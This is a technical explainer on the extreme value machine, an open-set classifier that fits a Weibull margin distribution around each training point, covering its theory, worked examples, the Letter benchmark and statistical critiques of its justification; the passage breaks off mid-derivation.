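# The extreme value machine: rejecting unknown classes with a Weibull margin model for each training point

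## Unknown classes, open space and the Weibull distribution

The extreme value machine (EVM) is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as images into classes. It can also label an input "unknown" if the input is unlike everything in its training data. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and a journal version followed in 2018. For each training point, the EVM halves the distances to the nearest points of other classes and fits a curve to the results. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The EVM labels an input unknown if it scores too low on every curve.

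### Why a fixed list of classes causes trouble

Most classifiers cannot give that answer. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a linear support vector machine (SVM) that learns to pick out dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. It separates the dogs from the rest with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the examples on either side. It then labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, no matter how far from the boundary. This includes a raccoon that falls on that side and an input a thousand times further away that resembles no animal. An SVM's confidence usually derives from the distance between the input and the boundary, so, as Rudd and colleagues point out, a wrongly accepted input far from any known data gets a high confidence score.

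Neural networks have the same weakness in a different form. Their last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ for the $K$ known classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}.$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes whatever the input is, and they depend only on the gaps between scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these gaps can grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common component that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and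 inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the gaps grow in proportion to the distance, and the leading class's probability tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction and assumes only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. Dividing all scores by a fixed constant, a standard remedy for overconfidence, does not change the limit.

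The theorem requires an unbounded input space. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images, and the argument for images rests on observation. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows a picture of rocks that a network labels as a baseball. It also discusses "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that no person would assign to a class but that networks label with high confidence. In the paper's experiments, a threshold on the softmax probability improved rejection somewhat but did not deal with the fooling images. A more elaborate method therefore has to outperform a threshold to justify its added complexity.

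Hein and colleagues also show that not all kinds of classifier are overconfident far from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores are weighted sums of bell curves centred on the training points, gives every class nearly the same probability once an input is far enough from all of those points. The EVM resembles the RBF network because its scores also fall with distance from stored training points.

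### Open-set and open-world recognition

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. Classification with a reject option is an older task that sounds similar, in which the classifier declines to answer if its confidence is low. But as Geng, Huang and Chen explain in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), that task still assumes that every input belongs to some known class. If a raccoon falls deep on the dogs' side of the decision boundary, the classifier labels it a dog with high confidence and doesn't reject it.

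Developers can of course collect examples of some uninteresting classes and train or tune a classifier to reject them. These are known unknowns. Nobody can collect examples of everything, though, and the difficult part of the task is the classes that nobody supplied. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how far a test departs from the closed case, which they call openness:

$$\text{openness} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}},$$

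where the three counts are the classes in training, the classes in testing and the classes to recognise. When all three are equal, openness is 0. Training on 15 letters of the alphabet and testing on all 26, with the original 15 as the ones to recognise, gives about 0.14.

Open-world recognition is open-set recognition in which rejected inputs later receive labels and are added to the classifier as new classes. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) formalised it with three required components: a recognition function that can reject inputs, a process that labels the rejected inputs (done by people in that paper), and a learning step that adds the new classes without retraining everything. Bendale and Boult wanted to avoid full retraining because training a neural network on 1,000 image classes then took five or six days, too long to repeat each time for a system that gets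 new classes every week.

### Measuring distance

Describing an input as "far from the data" requires a space and a way to measure distance in it. Raw pixels are a poor choice because a nearly invisible change to an image can make a network assign it to a different class, even though the image stays close to the original in pixel space. Bendale and Boult argue for measuring distance in a feature space instead. Deep features are the vector of numbers that a trained neural network computes for an input, usually in the layer before the output layer. In their largest experiment, Rudd and colleagues used 4,096 deep features per image from AlexNet, an image classifier.

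Two distances between feature vectors $x$ and $x'$ matter for the EVM, the Euclidean and the cosine distance:

$$d_E(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-x'_j)^2},\qquad d_C(x,x')=1-\frac{x\cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}.$$

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. Which of two points is nearer can depend on the distance used. The vector (1, 1) is nearer to (1, −1) than to (3, 3) in Euclidean distance (2 versus 2.8), but nearer to (3, 3) in cosine distance (0 versus 1). Rudd and colleagues used Euclidean distance on a letter dataset with 16 features, but found that it performed poorly on AlexNet features and switched to cosine distance there.

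### Open-space risk

Scheirer and colleagues turned the worry about distant inputs into a number. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts $x$ as a member of some known class, and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains all the training examples of that class and plenty of empty space besides. The open space $\mathcal{O}$ is the part of the ball far from every training example; Bendale and Boult make this exact by removing from $S_o$ a small ball of fixed radius around each example and calling the remainder open. The open-space risk is then

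$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

The numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts, and the denominator is the volume of everything it accepts inside the ball. The ratio is 0 if the classifier accepts nothing far from its training data, and near 1 if almost all of what it accepts is open space.

The dog classifier does very badly by this measure. Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius $r_y$, and the space between that ball and a larger one of radius $r_o$ counts as open. A classifier that accepts a half-space then has a risk of roughly $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$ in $d$ dimensions. If the outer ball is twice as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.99998 in sixteen. In any dimension, the risk tends to 1 as the outer ball grows.

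The formula measures volume and contains no information about where unknown classes lie. Scheirer and colleagues justify this by the principle of indifference. Far from the data there is no basis for preferring any label, so they make the risk proportional to volume. They call the formula only one theoretical possibility. A classifier can avoid open-space risk by accepting only a tiny region around each training point, but it would then recognise almost no new examples of the known classes. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the open-set problem as finding the function $f$ that minimises the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted error on the training data.

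### The two extreme value theorems

The curve in the EVM comes from the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take $n$ independent values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ from one distribution and let $\zeta_n$ be the largest. Suppose there are shifts $b_n$ and positive scalings $a_n$ such that, as $n$ grows,

$$P\!\left(\frac{\zeta_n-b_n}{a_n}\le z\right)\to F(z),$$

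where the limit $F$ does not put all its probability on a single value. Then $F$ belongs to the Gumbel, the Fréchet or the reversed Weibull family. Note the "suppose": the theorem restricts what the limit can be and does not guarantee that there is one.

Which family applies depends on the upper tail of the original distribution. Heavy-tailed quantities, where enormous values turn up now and then, lead to the Fréchet. The normal distribution leads to the Gumbel. Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 lead to the reversed Weibull, the only one of the three with a finite upper end. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, write all three as a single formula, the generalised extreme value distribution:

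$$G(z)=\exp\!\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right],$$

with location $\mu$, scale $\sigma$ and a parameter $\xi$ that selects the family: positive for the Fréchet, negative for the reversed Weibull, and zero (as a limit) for the Gumbel.

Distances have their bound at the other end, since they cannot fall below zero, and the EVM concerns the smallest of them. The smallest distance is minus the largest of the negated distances, so a change of sign brings the problem under the theorem, and changing the sign back turns the reversed Weibull into the ordinary one. A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Say that the probability of a distance below $t$ behaves like $c\,t^{\kappa}$ when $t$ is small. The smallest of $n$ independent distances, multiplied by $n^{1/\kappa}$, exceeds $t$ only if every one of the $n$ distances exceeds $t/n^{1/\kappa}$. The probability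 of that is about

$$\left(1-\frac{c\,t^{\kappa}}{n}\right)^{n}\to e^{-c\,t^{\kappa}},$$

which is a Weibull curve whose shape is the power $\kappa$. (A bound alone is not quite enough. If the probability near zero vanishes faster than any power of $t$, the limit can be of the Gumbel type.)

The companion Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns all the values above a high threshold $u$, not just the largest one. Under the same conditions, the excess $y$ over $u$ approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, $H(y)=1-(1+\xi y/\bar\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$, with the same $\xi$ but its own scale $\bar\sigma$. Vignotto and Engelke argue that the EVM should be based on this theorem instead of Fisher–Tippett, because the EVM fits its curve to several of the smallest distances in one sample.

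### The Weibull distribution

For a quantity $T$ that cannot be negative, the Weibull distribution function is

$$P(T\le t)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right],\qquad t\ge 0,$$

with scale $\lambda>0$ and shape $\kappa>0$. The EVM uses the complement, $\exp[-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}]$, the probability that $T$ exceeds $t$. This starts at 1 when $t=0$ and falls towards 0. The scale sets how far the curve reaches: doubling $\lambda$ doubles the distance at which it drops to any given height. The shape sets how abruptly it drops. All curves with the same scale cross at $t=\lambda$, where the value is $1/e$, about 0.37.

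| Shape $\kappa$ | Value at $t=0.5\lambda$ | Value at $t=\lambda$ | Value at $t=1.5\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

When the shape parameter is 1, the curve is an exponential decay, and when it is 2, the curve has the form of a Gaussian bell curve. Rudd and colleagues report that their fitted values are generally above 2, which makes the curve more like a plateau with a steep edge. The general form in *Weibull Distribution*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, has a third parameter, location, which sets where the distribution starts. The EVM fixes it at zero.

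### Earlier open-set classifiers

The EVM is a late one in a series of methods co-authored by Terrance Boult, one of its four inventors. The 1-vs-Set machine of Scheirer and colleagues adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's boundary and accepts only the slab between the two. This slab is much smaller than the region the SVM accepts but, as Geng and colleagues note, still unbounded. Its inventors count its risk as zero because the share of a ball that the slab fills shrinks towards zero as the ball grows. The ratio above divides by the accepted volume only, so by that measure the risk still tends to 1. The W-SVM, from Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, combines a one-class SVM with a binary SVM whose scores pass through Weibull fits, so that the probability of a class falls with distance from known data. Neither method suits a growing list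 of classes, so Bendale and Boult proposed the nearest non-outlier algorithm (NNO), which rejects an input too far from the mean of every class and learns a new class by computing one more mean. They also designed OpenMax for neural networks. It replaces the softmax layer with one that estimates the probability of an unknown class from Weibull fits to distances from class means. Rudd and colleagues criticised NNO for ignoring how the data are distributed around the class means, and the earlier SVM calibrations for applying extreme value theory only after training. Training the EVM consists of fitting a Weibull distribution for each training point.

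## Fitting a margin distribution around each training point

The fit for a training point $x_i$ uses only the other-class points, the training points whose class differs from that of $x_i$. It has five steps:

1. Compute the distance from $x_i$ to every other-class point $x_j$.
2. Halve each distance to get the margin distance, $m_{ij}=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$.
3. Keep the $\tau$ smallest margin distances. The number $\tau$ is the tail size, and the developer sets it before training.
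4. Find the Weibull scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ under which these $\tau$ values are most likely.
5. Store $x_i$ together with $\lambda_i$ and $\kappa_i$.

A new input $x'$ then gets an inclusion probability from $x_i$:

$$\Psi_i(x')=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i-x'\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right].$$

The formula takes the full distance from $x_i$ to the input. Only the distances in the fit are halves.

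The distance is halved because, as in an SVM, the boundary should stay as far as possible from both points, so it crosses the line between them at the midpoint. The margin of $x_i$ would then be half the distance to its nearest other-class point. But Rudd and colleagues point out that this neighbour is only one sample, and that another draw of training data would have put a different point there. They therefore treat each of the $\tau$ nearest other-class points as a possible nearest point and fit a distribution to the resulting margins. Later users tuned the factor of one half, although *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) notes that any other value gives a biased margin distribution.

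The fit pools points from all the other classes and leaves out the other points in the class of $x_i$. As Rudd and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore doesn't ensure that $\Psi_i$ is high at other training points of the same class. The fit also needs at least two classes, so Vignotto and Engelke had to leave the EVM out of a test on thyroid disease in which all the training examples came from one class, healthy patients.

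A Python package for the EVM, available on PyPI, follows the same steps. The user chooses the tail size, and the default multiplier is 0.5. The default distance is cosine, so repeating the original experiment on letters, which used Euclidean distance, requires changing that setting.

### The maximum-likelihood equations

Write $m_1,\dots,m_\tau$ for the margin distances kept for one point. The logarithm of their likelihood under a Weibull distribution is

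$$\ln L=\tau\ln\kappa-\tau\kappa\ln\lambda+(\kappa-1)\sum_j\ln m_j-\sum_j\left(\frac{m_j}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the scale in terms of the shape:

$$\lambda^{\kappa}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}.$$

Doing the same for $\kappa$ and substituting this result leaves one equation with one unknown:

$$\frac{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}\ln m_j}{\sum_j m_j^{\kappa}}-\frac{1}{\kappa}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j\ln m_j.$$

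This equation has no closed-form solution, so the computer finds $\kappa$ iteratively. Rudd and colleagues cap the number of iterations, which bounds the time each fit takes.

The equation for the scale makes the average of $(m_j/\lambda)^\kappa$ over the kept margins exactly 1. Since $(m_j/\lambda)^\kappa$ is $-\ln\Psi$ at distance $m_j$, the geometric mean of $\Psi$ over those margins is always $1/e$, or about 0.37. The curve therefore falls mostly across the range of the $\tau$ margins, and it can still be high at the smallest of them.

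Two kinds of data break the fit. If all $\tau$ margins are equal, the likelihood grows without limit as $\kappa$ increases, and the curve approaches a vertical step. If two points of different classes coincide, one margin is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so duplicate inputs with conflicting labels need to be resolved before training.

### A worked example

Suppose $\tau=5$ and the five nearest other-class points lie at distances 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 from $x_i$. The margin distances are half of these, or 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The average of their logarithms is 0.175, and solving the shape equation with this average gives $\kappa\approx 9.69$. The scale is then $\lambda\approx 1.263$.

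Rudd and colleagues describe $\Psi$ as designed to reach zero around the margin, halfway to the other-class data, with some softness because the fit uses several points. In the example, the inclusion probability is still about 0.90 at distance 1.0, halfway to the nearest other-class point. It falls to 0.54 at 1.2 and 0.005 at 1.5.

Multiplying every distance in the fit by a constant multiplies $\lambda$ by the same constant and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged, so halving the distances halves $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda$ would be about 2.53 without the halving, and $\Psi_i$ would be 0.90 at distance 2.0, where there is a training point of another class. With the halving, $\Psi_i$ at that distance is practically zero.

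### The Margin Distribution Theorem

Rudd and colleagues do not present the Weibull curve as one convenient choice among several. They argue that statistics guarantees it, and they call the argument the Margin Distribution Theorem. Its premises are these:

- The other-class points come from well-defined class distributions, and each gives one margin distance to $x_i$.
- There are sufficiently many of them. The theorem does not give a number.
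- A continuous margin distribution exists, and it is non-degenerate, meaning that it does not put all its probability on a single value.

"The Extreme Value Machine" concludes that the smallest margin distances of $x_i$ follow a Weibull distribution. The proof changes the sign of every margin distance and applies the Fisher–Tippett theorem, on the grounds that the premises satisfy the theorem's conditions. Because the values $-m_{ij}$ have an upper bound at zero, the proof selects the reversed Weibull from the three possible families. Changing the sign back gives the ordinary Weibull. Vignotto and Engelke object to several of these steps, including placing the bound at exactly zero.

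The formula for $\Psi$ follows from treating the margin of $x_i$ as a random quantity $M$ with the fitted Weibull distribution. An input at distance $d$ lies inside the margin if $M$ is greater than $d$, and $\Psi_i$ is the probability of that. So $\Psi_i=0.54$ at distance 1.2 means that, under the fitted model, there is a 54% chance that the margin of $x_i$ extends beyond 1.2. It does not mean that 54% of inputs at that distance belong to the class of $x_i$, because the fit contains no information about how common each class is or how many of its members lie at a given distance.

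Three of the EVM's four inventors had already used Weibull fits for rejection in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014). Their $P_I$-SVM trains an SVM for each class, then fits a Weibull distribution, including its location parameter, to the lowest positive scores that the SVM gives to that class's own examples. The EVM uses no SVM and instead fits a Weibull distribution for each training point to distances in the feature space, with the location parameter fixed at zero.

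### The decision rule

Each class takes the highest inclusion probability that any of its points gives to the input:

$$\hat P(\mathcal{C}_l\mid x')=\max_{i:\,y_i=\mathcal{C}_l}\Psi_i(x').$$

(The paper prints "argmax" here, which would return the index of a point instead of a probability.) The EVM then picks the class with the highest $\hat P$, or answers "unknown" if that value is below the rejection threshold $\delta$. Unlike softmax probabilities, the class scores do not have to sum to one, so all of them can be close to zero at once.

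The rule resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, but the two can disagree. In the example, the nearest other-class point to $x_i$ is $x_b$, at distance 2.0. Suppose $x_b$ is in a more crowded area, where the other-class points are half as far away as those around $x_i$. The fit for $x_b$ then has the same shape and half the scale, about 0.63. An input on the line between the two points, 1.1 from $x_i$ and 0.9 from $x_b$, has $x_b$ as its nearest neighbour. But $\Psi_i$ is 0.77 and $\Psi_b$ is practically zero, so the EVM chooses the class of $x_i$.

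This behaviour is deliberate. Rudd and colleagues list a "variable bandwidth" among the method's advantages, meaning that each point's reach adapts to its surroundings. The variable bandwidth also gives points far from all other classes a very long reach, even if their own class is compact.

A variant of the rule averages the $k$ largest inclusion probabilities in each class instead of using only the largest. Rudd and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 10 on validation data. They report that averaging improved accuracy by only 1–2% and performance fell for $k$ above 10. Averaging reduces the influence of a single stray training point. With $k=4$, an input that coincides with one training point but is far from the rest of that class gets a score of 0.25, where the original rule would give 1. The EVM then rejects the input if the threshold is above 0.25.

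### The acceptance radius

For a given threshold, each point accepts inputs up to a certain distance. The condition $\Psi_i(x')\ge\delta$ means that $(d/\lambda_i)^{\kappa_i}\le\ln(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the distance to the input. Solving for $d$ gives the acceptance radius:

$$r_i(\delta)=\lambda_i\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{1/\kappa_i}.$$

Without averaging, the EVM accepts an input as known exactly when it lies within the acceptance radius of at least one stored point, so the accepted region is a union of balls, each with its own radius. A threshold of $1/e$ makes each radius equal to that point's Weibull scale, and a threshold of zero makes every radius infinite, so the EVM rejects nothing.

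In the worked example, the radius is 1.22 at $\delta=0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta=0.05$. Lowering the threshold tenfold increases the radius by only 16% because the high shape parameter makes the edge of the curve steep. But volume grows quickly with radius in high dimensions, so in 16 dimensions the same 16% increase makes the ball's volume about eleven times as large.

Both radii exceed 1.0, which is half the distance to the nearest point of another class. Balls around points of different classes can therefore overlap, and the model assigns a point in the overlap to the class with the higher inclusion probability.

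The formula also shows how the fit handles an outlier. Suppose a mislabelled training point appears as an other-class point at distance 0.4 from $x_i$. The five smallest margin distances become 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A method that used only the nearest other-class point would shrink the margin to 0.2. The Weibull fit gives $\kappa\approx 2.70$ and $\lambda\approx 1.07$, and the radius at $\delta=0.5$ falls from 1.22 to 0.93. This agrees with Rudd and colleagues' statement that a few mislabelled points will not drag the margin to their own location.

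At the lower threshold of $\delta=0.05$, however, the radius rises from 1.41 to 1.60, because the wider spread of margins lowers the shape parameter and gives the curve a longer tail. Inputs further from $x_i$ are now accepted because a point from another class lies very close to it. Rudd and colleagues show the same flattening in a two-dimensional figure, where an outlier from another class makes one point's curve fall off more gradually, and they describe it as a soft margin. When the rejection threshold is low, label noise can therefore enlarge the accepted region.

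### Gaussian and Laplacian kernels

For two values of the shape $\kappa$, $\Psi$ has the form of a kernel that was already standard in machine learning. At $\kappa=2$ it is the Gaussian kernel, which *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) gives as $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$. The two are equal when $\gamma=1/\lambda^2$. At $\kappa=1$ it is the Laplacian kernel, $e^{-d/\lambda}$.

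An SVM with a Gaussian kernel also uses these curves, but with one value of $\gamma$ for all points. It adds them up with positive and negative weights and then adds a constant. Far from the training data the curves approach zero, leaving only the constant. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that such an SVM accepts a bounded region if and only if the constant is negative. The EVM takes the maximum of the curves instead of a weighted sum, and it has no constant.

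The EVM is also difficult to treat as a kind of SVM because SVM training relies on Mercer kernels. These are functions that equal an inner product in some space, possibly one with infinitely many dimensions. The function $\Psi$ is not a Mercer kernel when $\kappa>2$, and most of the fitted values of $\kappa$ are in that range, so Rudd and colleagues call their method kernel-free.

Rudd and colleagues also tested whether the shape needs to be fitted. Skipping the fits would save training time. The fitted scales were close to 1 on both of their datasets, letters and photographs, which they attribute to the normalisation of the input data. The shapes varied much more and had different distributions in the two datasets, so no single value was an obvious choice. When they fixed the shape at 1 and then at 2 and ran the open-set test on letters, the results were very poor, but they do not give the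 scores.

The worked example suggests a reason. The table shows the result of fitting the same five margin distances with the shape fixed in advance and only the scale estimated from the data.

| | Fitted shape, $\kappa\approx 9.69$ | Gaussian, $\kappa=2$ | Laplacian, $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale $\lambda$ | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| $\Psi$ at distance 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| $\Psi$ at distance 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
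| $\Psi$ at distance 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| $\Psi$ at distance 2.0 | practically 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Acceptance radius at $\delta=0.5$ | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance radius at $\delta=0.05$ | 1.41 | 2.09 | 3.59 |

The scale hardly changes, but the tails differ. At $\delta=0.05$, the Gaussian curve accepts inputs beyond the nearest other-class point, at 2.0, and the Laplacian curve accepts inputs beyond all five. A higher threshold would shrink the radii, but the test on letters used thresholds below 0.08.

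### The first test, on letters

The Letter dataset has 20,000 examples of the 26 letters of the alphabet, each described by 16 numerical features. It is easy as an ordinary classification task. For the open-set version, Rudd and colleagues followed a protocol from the earlier work on the W-SVM. They trained on 15 randomly chosen letters as known classes, tested first on those letters alone, and then added more and more of the remaining 11 as unknown classes. They repeated this 20 times with different random choices and averaged the results.

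The measure was F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the labels given that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of known examples that the classifier finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the version of the test that Jain and colleagues describe, rejecting a known letter counts as a miss and lowers recall. Rejecting an unknown letter counts as a true negative, which does not appear in the formula, so it helps the score only by avoiding a false label.

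For this test the EVM used a tail size of $\tau=75$ (0.5% of the 15,000 training points in the full dataset) and averaged the $k=4$ largest inclusion probabilities. Rudd and colleagues chose both values by cross-class validation, which treats some of the training classes as unknown. They compared the EVM with the W-SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier whose scores fall with distance, and an ordinary SVM whose scores were converted to probabilities by a standard method.

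The EVM performed about as well as the W-SVM, which had a slight advantage. Both stayed ahead of the other two methods, whose F1 fell much faster as unknown letters were added. The reasons to prefer the EVM on this dataset were therefore efficiency and flexibility. The W-SVM needs two trained SVMs for every class and cannot add new classes without retraining, and the EVM also stored far fewer points.

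Rudd and colleagues set the rejection threshold $\delta$ in this test to half the openness of the problem, which depends on the number of classes in the test. With 15 known letters and $u$ unknown ones, this gives $\delta=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\sqrt{30/(30+u)}\bigr)$. The threshold is 0 without unknown letters, 0.037 with five and 0.072 with all eleven.

A deployed system cannot compute this threshold, because nobody knows how many unknown classes it will meet. Geng and colleagues and *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) both make this objection to the W-SVM, whose threshold follows the same formula. In the Letter test, the formula helps the classifier. When there are no unknown letters, the threshold is zero, which turns rejection off in the one condition where rejecting can only do harm. The threshold then rises with the number of unknown letters.

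The W-SVM used the same formula, so the formula does not by itself favour the EVM over its closest competitor. But a threshold of 0.05 affects the methods differently. A steep Weibull curve drops below 0.05 soon after the margin, while another method's probabilities may stay above it over a much larger region. The ranking therefore depends partly on how well each method's scores suit very low thresholds. The F1 values are also probably higher than a user would get without knowing the number of unknown classes.

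In practice, Rudd and colleagues instead recommend setting $\delta$ by cross-class validation again, this time balancing accuracy on the known classes against rejection of the held-out ones. Vignotto and Engelke warn that this can mislead, since known classes carry no information about unknown ones. They prefer to fix the share of known examples that the classifier may wrongly reject, such as 5%, and derive the threshold from that. Their approach requires no assumptions about unknown classes, but it doesn't guarantee how many unknown inputs the classifier will reject.

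Vignotto and Engelke later repeated the Letter protocol with $\tau=75$ and the openness formula, comparing the EVM with two classifiers of their own that ignore the distances between known classes. One of these, which uses the generalised Pareto distribution, did best. The EVM and both new classifiers beat a one-class SVM, even though Vignotto and Engelke had tuned the SVM with examples of the unknown letters.

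Mendes Júnior and colleagues ran a broader comparison on about twenty datasets, including Letter. They trained on 3, 6, 9 or 12 randomly chosen classes, treated the rest as unknown, and repeated each setting ten times. They also replaced the usual parameter search with one designed for open-set problems. Their own method, an SVM whose training pushes the constant term below zero, ranked first on most of six measures, with the $P_I$-SVM and the EVM close behind. Boult co-authored the papers on all three methods. On data like this, with a modest number of features not produced by a neural network, the EVM is one of several methods that perform about equally well.

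## Does extreme value theory justify the fit?

Rudd and colleagues use the Margin Distribution Theorem to argue that a Weibull curve is the right one to fit. Good results on letters do not show this. The most thorough criticism comes from two statisticians, Vignotto and Engelke (2020), in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, the journal version of their earlier paper. They object to the lower bound of zero, the choice of theorem, the rejection threshold and the treatment of classes that lie far from the others. They consider the last problem the most important, and it also harms the method most in practice.

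### Classes with a gap between them

The fitted Weibull distribution starts at zero, which means that margins can be arbitrarily small. But suppose that a gap separates the class of $x_i$ from all the others, so that no other-class point can ever lie within distance 2.0 of $x_i$. Then no margin can be smaller than 1.0, and the distribution ought to start there. Vignotto and Engelke conclude that the EVM assumes that all classes occupy the same region and that no two are perfectly separated. They call this restrictive and hard to verify from data. (Their text puts an upper bound on the distance between separated classes where the argument needs a lower one.)

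The conclusion holds for two classes. It is a little too strong for three or more, because a bound of zero only requires each point to have some other class arbitrarily close by. For example, classes A and B can be far apart if class C overlaps both. Still, developers want features that put gaps between classes, so the objection applies to the kind of data on which the EVM should do well.

The practical effect is small. In the worked example, where the five margins run from 1.0 to 1.4, suppose that 1.0 is the true lower bound. The correct curve would stay at 1 up to that distance, where the fitted curve has already dropped to 0.90. This slightly lower score matters only if the rejection threshold is above 0.90. A curve that has to start at zero can also approximate one that starts farther out by becoming steeper. If the margins are 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4, the shape rises from 9.7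 to about 81, and the acceptance radius at $\delta=0.5$ is 10.22, in the middle of the margins.

Some evidence also favours the simpler Weibull curve. *Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) used extreme value fits to predict whether a recognition system's top match was correct. On scores from two face-recognition algorithms, Weibull fits gave more accurate predictions than the generalised extreme value distribution, which has an extra parameter and does not fix the bound in advance. This result supports the Weibull curve as a practical choice, but it comes from a different task from the EVM's and does not repair the proof.

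The steepening does undermine the theoretical meaning of the shape parameter. If other classes really do surround $x_i$, theory predicts the shape. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a review co-written by one of the two critics, give the underlying approximation. In $p$ dimensions, the probability that a random point falls within a small distance $t$ of a location $x_0$ is roughly the density there times the volume of a ball:

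$$P(D<t)\approx f(x_0)\,C_p\,t^{p},$$

where $C_p$ depends only on the dimension. The smallest margin should then have a Weibull shape of $p$ at every training point. On Letter that would be 16, or less if the data have a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning that they lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Rudd and colleagues found that the shapes varied over a wide range within each dataset. Local differences in intrinsic dimension could explain part of this. But the example with margins around 10 suggests that the shape mostly reflects how tightly the nearby margins cluster relative to their size.

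### The smallest margin or all the small margins

To apply the Fisher–Tippett theorem, statisticians divide their data into blocks, take the smallest value in each block and fit an extreme value distribution to those minima. The EVM has only one sample of margins for each training point and keeps the $\tau$ smallest. Selecting values by a cutoff calls for the generalised Pareto distribution instead, which is why Vignotto and Engelke prefer the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Rudd and colleagues mention that theorem in a footnote but do not use it in their proof.

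The best available defence of the fit comes from a 2010 paper by Scheirer and colleagues, which predates the EVM. They addressed the same problem for the scores that a recognition system produces when it compares an input with a gallery of stored examples. They imagine splitting the gallery into groups, called portfolios, and taking the best score in each. The highest scores overall are then likely to be the best in their own groups, so they are maxima and the Fisher–Tippett theorem applies. Scheirer and colleagues also caution that being in the tail is not enough, since the top values of any distribution still come from that distribution.

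The portfolio argument doesn't work for the EVM's fit, whatever the number of groups. Suppose the 75 nearest other-class points fall at random into 75 groups. On average, about 37% of the groups contain none of these points, so the 75 group minima are not the 75 smallest margins. With thousands of groups, nearly every one of the 75 smallest margins would be the minimum of its group. But the EVM would then be keeping only the 75 smallest of thousands of group minima, which is selection by a cutoff again.

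The two theorems are closely connected, so it is unclear how much harm the mismatch does. One important case has an exact answer.

### How the mismatch changes the curve

Let $u$ be the cutoff, roughly the largest margin kept, and suppose that the margins below it follow an exact power law:

$$P(m\le t\mid m\le u)=\left(\frac{t}{u}\right)^{a},\qquad 0\le t\le u.$$

The ball-volume approximation gives this form, with $a$ equal to the dimension. The form is also a generalised Pareto distribution, written in terms of the distance below the cutoff. The smallest margin in a large sample then has a Weibull distribution with shape $a$, so a correct analysis would recover $a$.

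The EVM instead puts all the kept margins into the Weibull shape equation. Write $v=m/u$. When $\tau$ is large, the sums in that equation approach averages under the power law:

$$E[\ln v]=-\frac1a,\qquad E[v^\kappa]=\frac{a}{a+\kappa},\qquad E[v^\kappa\ln v]=-\frac{a}{(a+\kappa)^2}.$$

Substituting them gives

$$\frac{1}{a+\kappa}+\frac{1}{\kappa}=\frac1a.$$

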